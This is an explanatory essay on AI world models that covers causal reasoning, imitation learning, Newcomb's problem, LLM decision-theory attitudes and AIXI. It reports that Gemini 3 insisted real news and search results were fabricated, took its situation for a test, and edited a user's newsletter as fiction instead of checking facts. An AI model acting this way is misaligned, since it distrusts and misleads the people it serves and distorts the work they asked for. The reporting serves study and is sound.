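# How an artificial agent's world model shapes its reasoning, and how to read it

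## What a world model is

A world model is whatever in an agent carries information about the states of its environment and how those states change, especially in response to the agent's actions. An agent is any system that takes in observations and acts on them, such as a warehouse robot, a chess program, or a language model that browses the web for someone. The idea of a world model is older than artificial intelligence, and the term has spread to so many kinds of system that Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous".

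A robot might, for example, be in a building with four rooms arranged in a square. The kitchen is in the north-west, the hall in the north-east, the office in the south-east and the store in the south-west. Doors join the kitchen to the hall, the hall to the office, and the office to the store. A wall with no door separates the kitchen from the store. The *state* is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, which here is the room the robot is in. The *actions* are to drive north, south, east or west, and the *goal* is to reach a charger in the store.

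The *transition function*, written P(s' | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. Suppose the wheels slip one time in ten, leaving the robot where it was. Then P(hall | kitchen, east) = 0.9 and P(kitchen | kitchen, east) = 0.1, while P(kitchen | kitchen, south) = 1 because of the wall. With these numbers a planner can compare routes before the robot moves. The sequence east, south, west takes it from the kitchen to the charger with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, and no other three moves can get it there. A robot that checks its position after each move, and repeats any move that failed, needs 3.3 moves on average to reach the charger.

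A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on its goal and what it has observed. The robot here needs only four lines: in the kitchen, drive east; in the hall, drive south; in the office, drive west; in the store, stop. This policy works without a transition function. Whoever wrote it had to know the layout of the building, but the robot does not consult a layout when it runs.

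Zhu lets the policy depend on the whole history of observations and actions, because a single observation often doesn't determine the state. Suppose the kitchen and the office look the same to the camera, and the robot starts in one or the other with equal probability. It tries to drive east. If it sees the hall, it began in the kitchen. If the view stays the same, either it is in the office (probability 0.5), where a wall blocks the way east, or it is in the kitchen and the wheels slipped (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). The office is now ten times as likely as the kitchen. Engineers call this kind of probability distribution over possible states a belief state, and a program can update it after every move.

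### Two senses of the term

The calculation used an estimate of where the robot is and a rule about what driving east does. People call both of them world models, but the first represents the current state and the second predicts what actions will lead to.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use the first sense. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner controlled by a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs motor commands. The world is a real living room, and the world model is the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. By their definition, the network contains this model if a simple function, such as a linear one, converts the network's internal numbers into that position. The network has *learned* the model only if no equally simple function can compute the position directly from the camera image.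 The definition does not require the network to be able to simulate anything.

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) requires a world model to predict how the environment changes in response to particular actions, to run for many steps by taking its own predictions as input, and to serve some decision. The vacuum cleaner's position on the floor plan does not meet these requirements. Li and colleagues also see little use in saying that a program has a "model" of tic-tac-toe if it predicts every next board from a lookup table, even if its predictions are accurate.

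Other writers treat representation and prediction as aspects of one thing. In *Physical AI* (2026), the representation of a cup includes its shape, its position and the fact that it spills when tilted, and prediction works out what a given tilt would do. But a system can be good at one and bad at the other. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) notes that a system may infer a compact and useful state yet render the future badly, while a video generator may produce realistic futures but lose hidden state or causal structure. Evidence for one is therefore not evidence for the other. For example, showing that a robot's network encodes "office" does not show that it encodes what driving west from the office would do.

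Predicting from an observation is different from predicting the effect of an action. Suppose a caretaker comes in on half of all days, and on those days unlocks the office and turns on the hall light. A robot that only watches will find that whenever the light is on, the office is open. If the robot turns on the light itself, the chance that the office is open stays at one half. In symbols, P(open | light on) = 1 but P(open | do(light on)) = 0.5, where do(x) marks an *intervention*, which sets a variable to a value from outside. A *causal model* is a set of variables with rules for which ones determine which. Here the caretaker determines both the light and the door, and neither determines the other. To work out the effect of turning on the light, we replace the rule for the light with the value "on" and leave the other rules alone.

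*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes a ladder with three rungs: observed regularities at the bottom, the evaluation of possible actions in the middle, and counterfactuals, or how things would have gone had something been different, at the top. A transition function belongs on the middle rung because the agent itself sets the action, but training data often come from the bottom rung. Zhu points out that a model trained on video without a record of actions averages over whatever the people in the footage were doing, which limits its use for planning.

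### From Craik to learned world models

In the classic statement of the idea, *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism has in its head a "small-scale model" of its surroundings and of the things it could do there, and can therefore try out alternatives before committing to one. Because the model includes the organism's possible actions, it can be used to predict their results as well as to represent the surroundings. By a model Craik meant a physical system with the same "relation-structure" as the process it imitates. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like a tide, but it combines oscillations so that its output follows the water level. Craik added that every working model is an analogy and is bound to break down somewhere.

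In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), Edward Tolman described an experiment in which rats learned a roundabout route to food. The experimenters then blocked that route and opened a fan of eighteen paths. The most popular path, which 36% of the rats took, ran close to where the food had been. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned something more like a map than a chain of turns, but later experimenters who rebuilt the maze did not reliably get the same result. Readers usually take the article as a break with behaviourism, the school that made observable behaviour the subject matter of psychology, but Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman was continuing an old quarrel among behaviourists. If so, the "map" may have been a more modest claim about what happens in a rat's mind than later readers thought.

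Early robotics implemented Craik's idea literally. Shakey, a robot at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, sensed its surroundings, constructed a model of them, and passed the model to a planner that could work from it alone. Robots of this design were very slow and spent most of their computing time on perception and model-building. One of them, the Stanford Cart, lost track of its position when shadows moved with the sun. Brooks (1991) concluded in *Intelligence Without Reason* that "the world is its own best model", and he built robots that kept consulting their sensors instead of maintaining a central model.

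The slogan is stronger than Brooks's position. He objected to a complete, objective inventory of objects, but he allowed that such robots could hold internal state. He also cited with approval a game-playing program by Agre and Chapman that represented the bee chasing it at the moment, rather than tracking a particular "Bee-27". That representation is information about the state of an environment, so on the broad definition it is a very partial world model.

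Researchers later returned to world models as something machines could learn. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton were already combining learned predictions with action around 1990. Zidan and colleagues credit 2018 work by David Ha and Schmidhuber with popularizing the term. In that work, one network compressed each 64-by-64-pixel video frame into 32 numbers, and a second predicted how those numbers would change. Ha and Schmidhuber could then train a policy entirely inside the predictions and transfer it back to the real task. DeepMind's MuZero later played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level using a learned model that predicted only what planning needed, such as rewards, without reconstructing the board. In this approach, errors typically grow over long predicted sequences, and a policy trained on those sequences can learn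 to exploit the model's mistakes.

### Explicit and implicit world models

The world model in the systems of Ha and Schmidhuber and of DeepMind is *explicit*, meaning that engineers built it as a separate component and know where it is. It can still be hard to read. For example, nothing in MuZero's training requires its internal states to match the board. The alternative is model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy directly from reward and, like the robot's four-line policy, has no component for prediction.

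A network trained only to act may still learn about its surroundings. Li and colleagues cite reports of map-like structure inside navigation agents whose designers gave them no map. A world model is *implicit* if nobody built it in as a separate part and outsiders must infer it from the agent's behaviour or internals. A theorem gives conditions under which an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain one.

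Language models are the case that people argue about most. Their basic training task is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a great mass of text, and nothing in the task mentions an environment. But much of the text describes events, actions and consequences. Zhu makes the connection precise for transcripts in which observations and actions alternate. Write h for the history so far, g for the task, a for the next action and o' for the observation after it. Then

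p(o', a | h, g) = π(a | h, g) × p(o' | h, a, g).

The first factor on the right is a policy, and the second predicts what the action leads to. A network that learns to continue such transcripts learns both, with one training objective and one set of parameters. Zhu counts as evidence a network that was trained only on Othello moves and came to represent the board. But Zhu also warns that plausible continuations do not guarantee accurate predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

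Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) concluded that the language models of the time had "bags of heuristics", unconnected rules of thumb that cover particular situations and sometimes contradict one another. The disagreement over whether language models have world models is partly about words. A collection of such rules can contain a lot of information about an environment without forming a consistent map of it. How close a network's rules come to forming one has to be tested for each network and task.

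Recent robotics work has also made the two kinds harder to tell apart. Zhu describes Fast-WAM, a controller trained to predict future video frames along with actions. In use, it can choose actions without generating the frames, and it performs about as well as controllers that generate both. Whatever it learned from predicting frames still shapes its actions, but there is no separate simulator to inspect.

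### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar *layers*. Training sets the network's *weights*, which are numbers that then stay fixed. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they change with every input. If a network has an implicit world model that tracks which room a robot is in, the current room would show up in its activations.

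At each token's position in the text the transformer holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which at the start encodes only the token and its place in the sequence. Every layer then makes two additions to it. With h for the vector as it enters the layer,

h' = h + Attention(h), and then h'' = h' + MLP(h').

Attention brings in information from other positions, and in a language model only from earlier ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. The vector h'' goes on to the next layer, and the last layer's output determines the prediction of the next token. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, and researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, no layer has to rebuild all the useful information. The equations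 leave out a rescaling step called normalisation, an approximation that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also uses.

This additive design makes the field's two main tools workable. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some fact about the world from a network's activations. The simplest kind computes w·h + b, where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and predicts "office" if the result is positive and "kitchen" if it is not. Researchers fit w and b to examples where they already know the room. An *activation edit* changes the vector, for instance to h + αv, where v is a direction the researcher chooses and α sets the size of the change. The remaining layers then run on the altered vector. All layers share one stream, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains, so a direction found at one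 layer can also have a meaning at others.

A probe can show that a model's activations contain certain information, and editing those activations can test whether the model uses it. Suppose a language model steers the four-room robot by typing commands, and a probe recovers the robot's current room from the model's activations. The model may still not use that information. To test this, a researcher edits the activations from "kitchen" towards "office". If the next command changes from "east" to "west", the model was using the information to choose the robot's route.

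This leaves two questions about any agent. The first is how its conclusions and actions would change if its world model were different but its goal and observations stayed the same. The second is how an outsider can find out what the world model is, whether from the agent's choices or from its activations. An outsider can learn very little from a single choice. A robot that leaves the kitchen for the hall may be heading for the store with an accurate map, or it may be looking for the charger with a map that wrongly places it in the hall.

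## How an agent's causal picture changes what it concludes and does

Two agents with the same data and goal can still act differently because they disagree about what causes what. Suppose a machine has a warning light that is on half the time. The machine overheats with probability 0.9 when the light is on and 0.1 when the light is off. Two agents have watched the machine long enough to know these figures, and both want to keep it cool. One believes the light causes the heat, perhaps because the light shares a circuit with a heating element. The other believes the heat causes the light to turn on, as it would if a temperature sensor controlled the light.

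More observation will not show which agent is right. The light is on and the machine is hot 45% of the time. The first agent calculates this as P(on) × P(hot | on) = 0.5 × 0.9, and the second as P(hot) × P(on | hot), which is also 0.5 × 0.9. They also agree on the probabilities of the other three combinations of light and heat, so they expect the same observations. Both draw the same conclusion about the heat from seeing the light, but they disagree about what happens if someone switches the light off.

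| Chance of overheating | If the light causes the heat | If the heat causes the light |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sees that the light is off | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| An agent switches the light off without looking first | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the heat causes the light, switching the light off doesn't affect the heat, so the chance of overheating is its average, 0.5. Suppose overheating does $100 of damage and shutting the machine down for the day costs $20. The first agent switches off the light and expects to lose $10. The second would expect to lose $50 from doing the same, so it shuts the machine down.

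The 0.5 applies only to an agent that has not looked at the light. If the second agent has just seen the light on, the chance of overheating is 0.9 and stays there after the agent pulls out the bulb. A third possibility is that a heavy load both heats the machine and turns on the light. The chance of overheating after the light is switched off is then 0.5 again, but cooling the machine with a fan would not turn the light off, whereas it would if heat controlled the light. Switching the light off on ten randomly chosen occasions can help distinguish the two agents' causal pictures, which watching alone cannot do. The first agent expects the machine to overheat about once and the second about five times.

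### Causal confusion in imitation learning

There are proofs that an agent robust to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, but ordinary training often rewards much less. Imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns from recordings to predict the expert's actions from their observations. A network can do this well for the wrong reason, and *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses the example of a car to illustrate the problem.

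Two networks learn to drive by imitating a human driver on video. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, while the other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Because braking lasts for many video frames, a lit light in one frame strongly predicts that the driver will be braking in the next, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. When this network drives on the road, nobody else presses the pedal, so the light stays off and the car does not brake for a pedestrian. The second network drives better despite having less information, because it had to learn to brake for pedestrians without relying on the light.

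P(brake | light on) is high in the recordings, but do(light on) should make no difference to whether an expert driver brakes. If a mechanic had wired the light to stay on, the driver would not brake in response. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the road hazard as a hidden common cause of both the braking and the light.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the observations in several standard tasks. In the video game Pong, they showed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. The network that saw this number predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings more accurately but played worse. They also cited earlier driving results by Wang and colleagues in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert better than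 one that did not, but drove worse. Its distance score was 145 instead of 269, and it averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though the collision counts varied a lot.

Their remedy was to treat the causes of the expert's actions as unknown. With n input variables there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, and they trained one network that could act on any of them. They then searched for the right set by intervention. In one method, they asked the expert what to do in situations where policies based on different sets disagreed. In the other, they ran the policies and favoured those that earned more reward.

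Later researchers found the same kind of mistake elsewhere. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study of three robot tasks in which the learned *reward function*, the measure of success the robot is trained to maximise, relied on the wrong features even when people had supplied many comparisons between possible behaviours. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call this family of failures a "standing hazard". They also note that some researchers reject the causal diagnosis and blame distribution shift, which arises when a cloned policy's own actions lead it into situations the expert never recorded. The two explanations seem largely compatible. The shift exposes the policy's dependence on the brake light, and that dependence is why this particular shift does so much harm.

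Guo and colleagues give an example of a problem that more data cannot fix. A large robot policy with fixed weights proposes an action b. When the proposal is bad, a human operator takes over and performs h instead. A small network then learns to output the correction, h − b, which the robot will add to future proposals. If the small network receives b as an input, it can cancel b and must learn all of h from a handful of takeovers, which discards everything the large policy had learned. They prove that training the correction this way is equivalent to training a new policy from scratch, so they hide b from the small network. With two hours of human data, the complete method raised the success rate on a real task of inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% for the uncorrected robot to 53.3%, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding b.

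### How language models judge causes

We can learn what a driving agent trained by imitation depends on by watching what it does. With a language model, we can also ask questions, and psychologists have long had a test that shows what a reasoner treats as the cause and what it treats as the effect.

Suppose a blocked fan and a coolant leak each occur on one day in ten, independently. Either one always makes a machine overheat, and nothing else does. On a day when the machine overheats, the chance that the fan is blocked is 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53. If a mechanic finds a leak, the chance falls back to 0.1, because the leak already accounts for the heat. Psychologists call this drop *explaining away*. It depends on both faults being causes of overheating. If overheating instead caused both faults, and nothing else connected them, a mechanic who knew the machine had overheated would learn nothing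 more about the fan by finding a leak.

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than twenty language models eleven questions that 48 undergraduates had answered in an earlier experiment. The questions were about networks like this one, presented as stories about the weather, the economy or society that described which things caused which. Each question asked for a probability from 0 to 100. The stories gave no base rates or causal strengths, so no particular number was correct, and the researchers checked whether the answers followed the right pattern. They measured explaining away as how much more probable a cause is when the other cause is absent than when it is present, given that the effect has occurred. This difference is 0.9 in the fan example. It was only about 0.1 for the students, and much larger for most of the models. The stories described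 the causes as independent, but when the students knew nothing about the effect, they still judged one cause more likely if the other was present, which most of the models did not do.

Models have changed quickly on this test. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) compared four models and found that GPT-4o explained away most strongly, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro did not at all. By the end of that year, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025) reported that 27 of 30 models explained away, 24 of them more than people did.

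It would be a mistake to read this as a simple victory for the models. Dettki and colleagues fitted each set of answers with the formula

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are 1 if a cause is present and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. For most models the fit gave strong causes and a small b. The students' answers fitted weaker causes and a larger b, as if they assumed that the story had left things out. The prompts did not specify whether to ignore unmentioned causes, and in a real engine room the students' assumption would often be the safer one. Irrelevant sentences in the prompt also weakened explaining away in many models, and instructions to reason step by step largely restored it.

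### Predicting what an intervention will do

In those experiments, the prompt supplied the causal links. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict the effects of changes in a world whose workings they had to supply or infer themselves. It used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations trade, fight and make alliances over hundreds of turns. The test contains 475 game worlds and 1,900 decision points. At each decision point, a model reads text reports of the game so far and forecasts quantities such as a civilization's economy or military strength.

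For the intervention questions, the researchers edited a saved game, for example by changing a treasury or one civilization's attitude to another, and ran it forward alongside an unedited copy. They told the model about the edit and asked it to forecast again. They also made *placebo* edits, which had little or no relevant effect. Their capture score compares the change a model predicted with the change that occurred. An exact prediction scores 1, and predicting no change scores 0. If an edit raises a quantity by 10 and the model predicts a rise of 25, the error is 15 and the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5.

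All eleven models scored below zero on capture in the basic version of the test, so each would have done better by predicting that the edits would change nothing. The table shows four of the models. A forecasting score of 0 means the model did no better than extending the trend, and a direction score of 0 means it did no better than chance at predicting whether a quantity would rise or fall.

| | Forecasting | Capture | Direction |
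|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | −0.60 | 0.28 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.03 | −0.65 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a game manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.92 |

GLM-5.3 was the best forecaster of the eleven and gpt-oss-120b the worst, yet they were about equally good at predicting the direction of an effect. Most models beat chance on direction, so the low capture scores do not show that they had the direction of effects wrong. The models' main fault was over-reaction. They changed their forecasts about as much for the placebos as for the real edits, and between 17% and 35% of their predictions in the right direction were more than twice the true size.

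In the row with the manual, GPT-5.6 Sol had the same observations as in the row for the model alone, plus a manual containing the game's rules and regularities from 447 other worlds. With that help, its capture score rose from −0.60 to 0.13. GPT-5.6 Sol also improved when the researchers had it write a program simulating the game before answering, though they tried this at only 30 decision points. To save money, they ran the two strongest closed models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at medium effort on a tenth of the questions, so these models' scores may understate what they can do.

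These weaknesses seem to affect decisions too. In a smaller experiment, language models advised an agent playing the game. Compared with letting the agent review its own plan, advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised its score by 1.40 and 1.28 points. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66 points, although Kimi K3 forecast better than either of them.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, people disagree about what to do even though everyone knows all the facts, so an experiment can't settle the argument as it can the one about the warning light. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version that *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses, a transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box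 or take both. A predictor that has been right in 99% of past cases has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) sets out Nozick's two arguments. In the evidential argument, the choice is evidence of what the predictor did. Taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. In the causal argument, the money is already in place, so the choice can't change the probability p that the opaque box is full. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. The evidential argument uses P(full | one box) = 0.99,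 while the causal argument uses P(full | do(one box)) = p.

The two theories agree about the warning light. An evidential reasoner considers what it means that it switched the light off, not just that the light is off. If that decision is unrelated to the temperature, its answer is 0.5, the same as a causal reasoner's. The theories give different answers only when the decision itself is evidence about something it does not cause.

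Defenders of the evidential view point out that agents who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while those who take both usually leave with a thousand. Defenders of the causal view reply that the predictor rewards people for being predictably irrational, and that a friend who could see into the opaque box would always advise taking both. They also offer a counterexample in which a genetic lesion causes both lung cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Someone who enjoys smoking then has no reason to stop, yet naive evidential reasoning implies that they should, because smoking is a sign of the lesion. Some evidential theorists answer that a person who has already noticed the desire to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion by lighting a cigarette.

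A third position, *functional decision theory*, due to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, changes the causal picture by treating a choice as the output of a decision procedure. The predictor succeeds by working out what that same procedure will do, so an agent that imagines changing the procedure's output must also imagine the prediction changing. On this view the agent should take one box. It should also smoke, because the lesion does not depend on any decision procedure. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) likewise judges that the evidential and causal theories both misdescribe the environment's causal structure. A causal theorist can reply that the prediction is in the past however the agent arrives at its choice. An agent that takes one box may accept that taking the box does not fill it, but have a different view of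 what choosing is.

### What language models choose

Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theorist, wrote most of the questions in DTBench, the standard test of how language models reason about such problems. According to Epoch AI, a research group, it has 407 *capability* questions with correct answers and 130 *attitude* questions about which theory a model favours. In one capability question, which *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reproduces, Alice will soon face a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the model must judge whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Current models therefore understand what each theory recommends, and their attitudes are unlikely to come from confusion.

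In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal check from early 2026, put the problem to seven leading models, and all seven took one box. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, taking both boxes was the most popular answer, at about 39%. A follow-up question in the check cut the million to $1,001. With that prize and a 99% accurate predictor, even the evidential calculation favours taking both boxes, with an expected payoff of about $1,010 against $991. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both, but Grok 4 worked out the same figures as DeepSeek and still took one. Six of the models also chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, and the seventh declined to answer. Functional decision theory recommends taking one box and smoking, but the pattern is only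 suggestive, because the check used so few conversations and its prompt asked for "personal" answers.

The models may be repeating a view that is common in their training text. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the philosopher David Freeborn gave the 2020 survey to a range of models and found that they often agreed with one another where philosophers were divided. He suggests training data and system prompts as possible reasons. The attitude questions are also imperfect. One in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that a new agent will behave as causal decision theory prescribes. "No" counts as the causal answer, though a model could say no without accepting the theory.

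Training can change these attitudes without anyone arguing for a theory. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on games against copies of itself. If both copies cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The training reinforced answers that scored above the average of a group of copies. A cooperator can never beat that average, because any defector in the group does better, so the training favoured defection and the causal reasoning that supports it.

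After training on these games, Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers changed from evidential to causal and 2 changed the other way. The games were far simpler than anything in normal training, so the size of the effect in released models is unknown. The new attitude also depended on how the question was worded. The model answered yes 18 times out of 20 when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy of oneself, up from none before training. But it never answered yes, before or after training, when asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose users typically favour taking one box, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game.

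## How assumptions about what exists, and about itself, shape an agent's behaviour

An experiment can settle whether a light causes heat or heat causes the light, but an agent is harder to correct if its world model implies that the evidence is fake.

Suppose a language model's training text ends in 2024 and someone is using it in 2026. The model assigns a probability of 0.01 to "it is 2026", 0.05 to "it is 2024 and someone is showing me fabricated material", and 0.94 to "it is 2024 and nothing is odd". The user then shows it a news article dated 2026, which is equally likely under the first two hypotheses and impossible under the third. Using Bayes' rule, the model multiplies each probability by the chance of seeing the article under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of the third hypothesis falls to 0, and the probability of fabrication rises to 0.05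 / (0.01 + 0.05), or about 0.83.

A second agent might start out expecting people to use it mostly after its training text ends. It would draw the opposite conclusion from the same article.

| | First agent, before | First agent, after | Second agent, before | Second agent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is 2026 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| It is 2024 and the material is fabricated | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
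| It is 2024 and nothing is odd | 0.94 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

Both agents calculated correctly, but the first started with a mistaken probability of 0.01, and more articles will not correct that error. If a hundred articles are as probable under fabrication as in a real 2026, the odds stay at five to one in favour of fabrication. The agent needs evidence that is hard to fake. If the results from a search tool are ten times as probable in a real 2026 as under fabrication, the odds become two to one in favour of 2026.

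BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access to Google's language model Gemini 3, told it that the date was 17 November 2025. The model's training data ran only through 2024, and it replied that he was trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then noticed that he had not turned on the model's search tool. Once he did, Gemini 3 looked up the news, accepted the date and apologised. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* gives the same account, though the story comes from Karpathy's own description of one conversation.

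If the images were genuine, so were the details that the model took for signs of forgery. The calculation also suggests that the search tool helped because a user can easily paste in a fake screenshot but would struggle to control search results. An agent can still avoid the conclusion by supposing that someone controls the search tool too. *Gemini's hypothetical present*, a post from early 2026, describes cases in which Gemini 3 Pro had working search and still reasoned that the results were "almost certainly simulated". Evidence can't rule out a hypothesis that explains every possible observation, like the one Asimov's fictional robot Cutie defends.

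In one of these cases, the user asked who led the US Department of War. Gemini answered correctly, although its reasoning had treated the news reports as signs of "alternate reality or satire". The answer alone did not reveal that the model doubted its sources. Sometimes the doubt does affect the work. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025), a writer asked the model to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The instructions gave the correct date, but Gemini treated it as part of a fiction and began editing for "internal consistency". An editor who believes a text is fiction will check it for consistency but may not check its facts.

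Nobody outside Google knows why Gemini 3 reasons this way. A commenter on the 2026 post suggested that it may be a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Someone in the discussion also proposed teaching models that search results will one day surprise them, which would mean raising the 0.01 in the example.

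### An agent outside its own world model

Gemini 3's mistake was partly about itself, since it took the end of its training data for the present. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has a more basic problem of this kind. Marcus Hutter defined it in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence. No real computer could run it, because it considers every environment that a program could describe, giving simpler ones more weight at the start. After each observation it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted the observation best, and it chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Its predictions have the form

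ξ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) = Σ w_ν × ν(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ),

where the a's are AIXI's actions, the e's are its percepts (observations and rewards), each ν is a possible environment, and w_ν is that environment's starting weight.

The actions appear only to the right of the bar. Each hypothesis therefore describes what AIXI will perceive if it acts in a certain way, but not what makes AIXI act. Suppose AIXI controls the robot in the four-room building, and a press in the store would crush the robot's computer. AIXI can represent a future in which the camera image goes black and the rewards stop, but not one in which nothing is left to choose the next action. Its plans therefore include actions after the press comes down. AIXI cannot correct this error from experience, because it learns nothing after its computer is crushed. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls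 AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the body. In AIXI's world model, no event in the environment can overwrite its policy.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) found a partial answer in the existing mathematics. AIXI's hypotheses can assign the possible percepts probabilities that add up to less than 1. If a hypothesis assigns 0.6 to a bright image, 0.3 to a dark one and 0 to everything else, the missing 0.1 can stand for the probability that the agent dies and perceives nothing more.

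On this reading, the longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that it will keep surviving. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to a safe environment and one that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. After it survives 20 steps, the probability of the dangerous environment is 0.9²⁰ / (1 + 0.9²⁰), or about 0.11, and the estimated chance of dying on the next step has fallen from 0.05 to about 0.01. The 2016 paper proves that this estimate tends to zero along the path AIXI follows. AIXI may still expect an action it has never tried to kill it.

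Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't affect what an agent chooses, but it can change the choice of an agent that can die. A dead agent collects nothing, which counts as a reward of 0 at every later step. An agent that expects ten more steps at 0.5 each therefore prefers living, which is worth 5. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward it collects, the same ten steps are worth −5 while death is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die.

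Missing probability lets AIXI represent that its history might end, but not that its computer is an object in the room, which someone could move, copy or alter to change its choices. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts Alexei, who like AIXI stands outside the world he acts on, with Emmy, who is inside hers, smaller than it, and made of the same sort of parts as everything else there. The essay divides the study of agents like Emmy into four problems. *Decision theory*, which includes Newcomb's problem, is about how to compare actions when the agent is part of what it is reasoning about. *Embedded world-models* is about how an agent can model a world larger than itself. *Robust delegation* is about building a successor that keeps the agent's goals, and *subsystem alignment* is about stopping the agent's own parts from working against it.

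Modelling the world is even harder when it contains other agents of the same kind. AIXI considers environments whose probabilities a program can approximate arbitrarily closely from below. AIXI's own behaviour is not computable even in this weak sense, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is not among the first one's hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that analyses of how such an agent learns usually assume that the true environment is one of its hypotheses, so they do not apply here. The paper instead proposes a framework in which agents predict their own actions as well as their observations.

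*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examines joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that uses the same rules to explain both its actions and its percepts. Researchers had usually assumed without proof that this would fail, but the paper's results are mixed. Because the same rules explain both, the agent can treat its own action as evidence about the world. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should do this in Newcomb's problem. A language model trained on transcripts of actions and observations is in a similar position, because it learns to predict both.

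### Believing that a situation is real or a test

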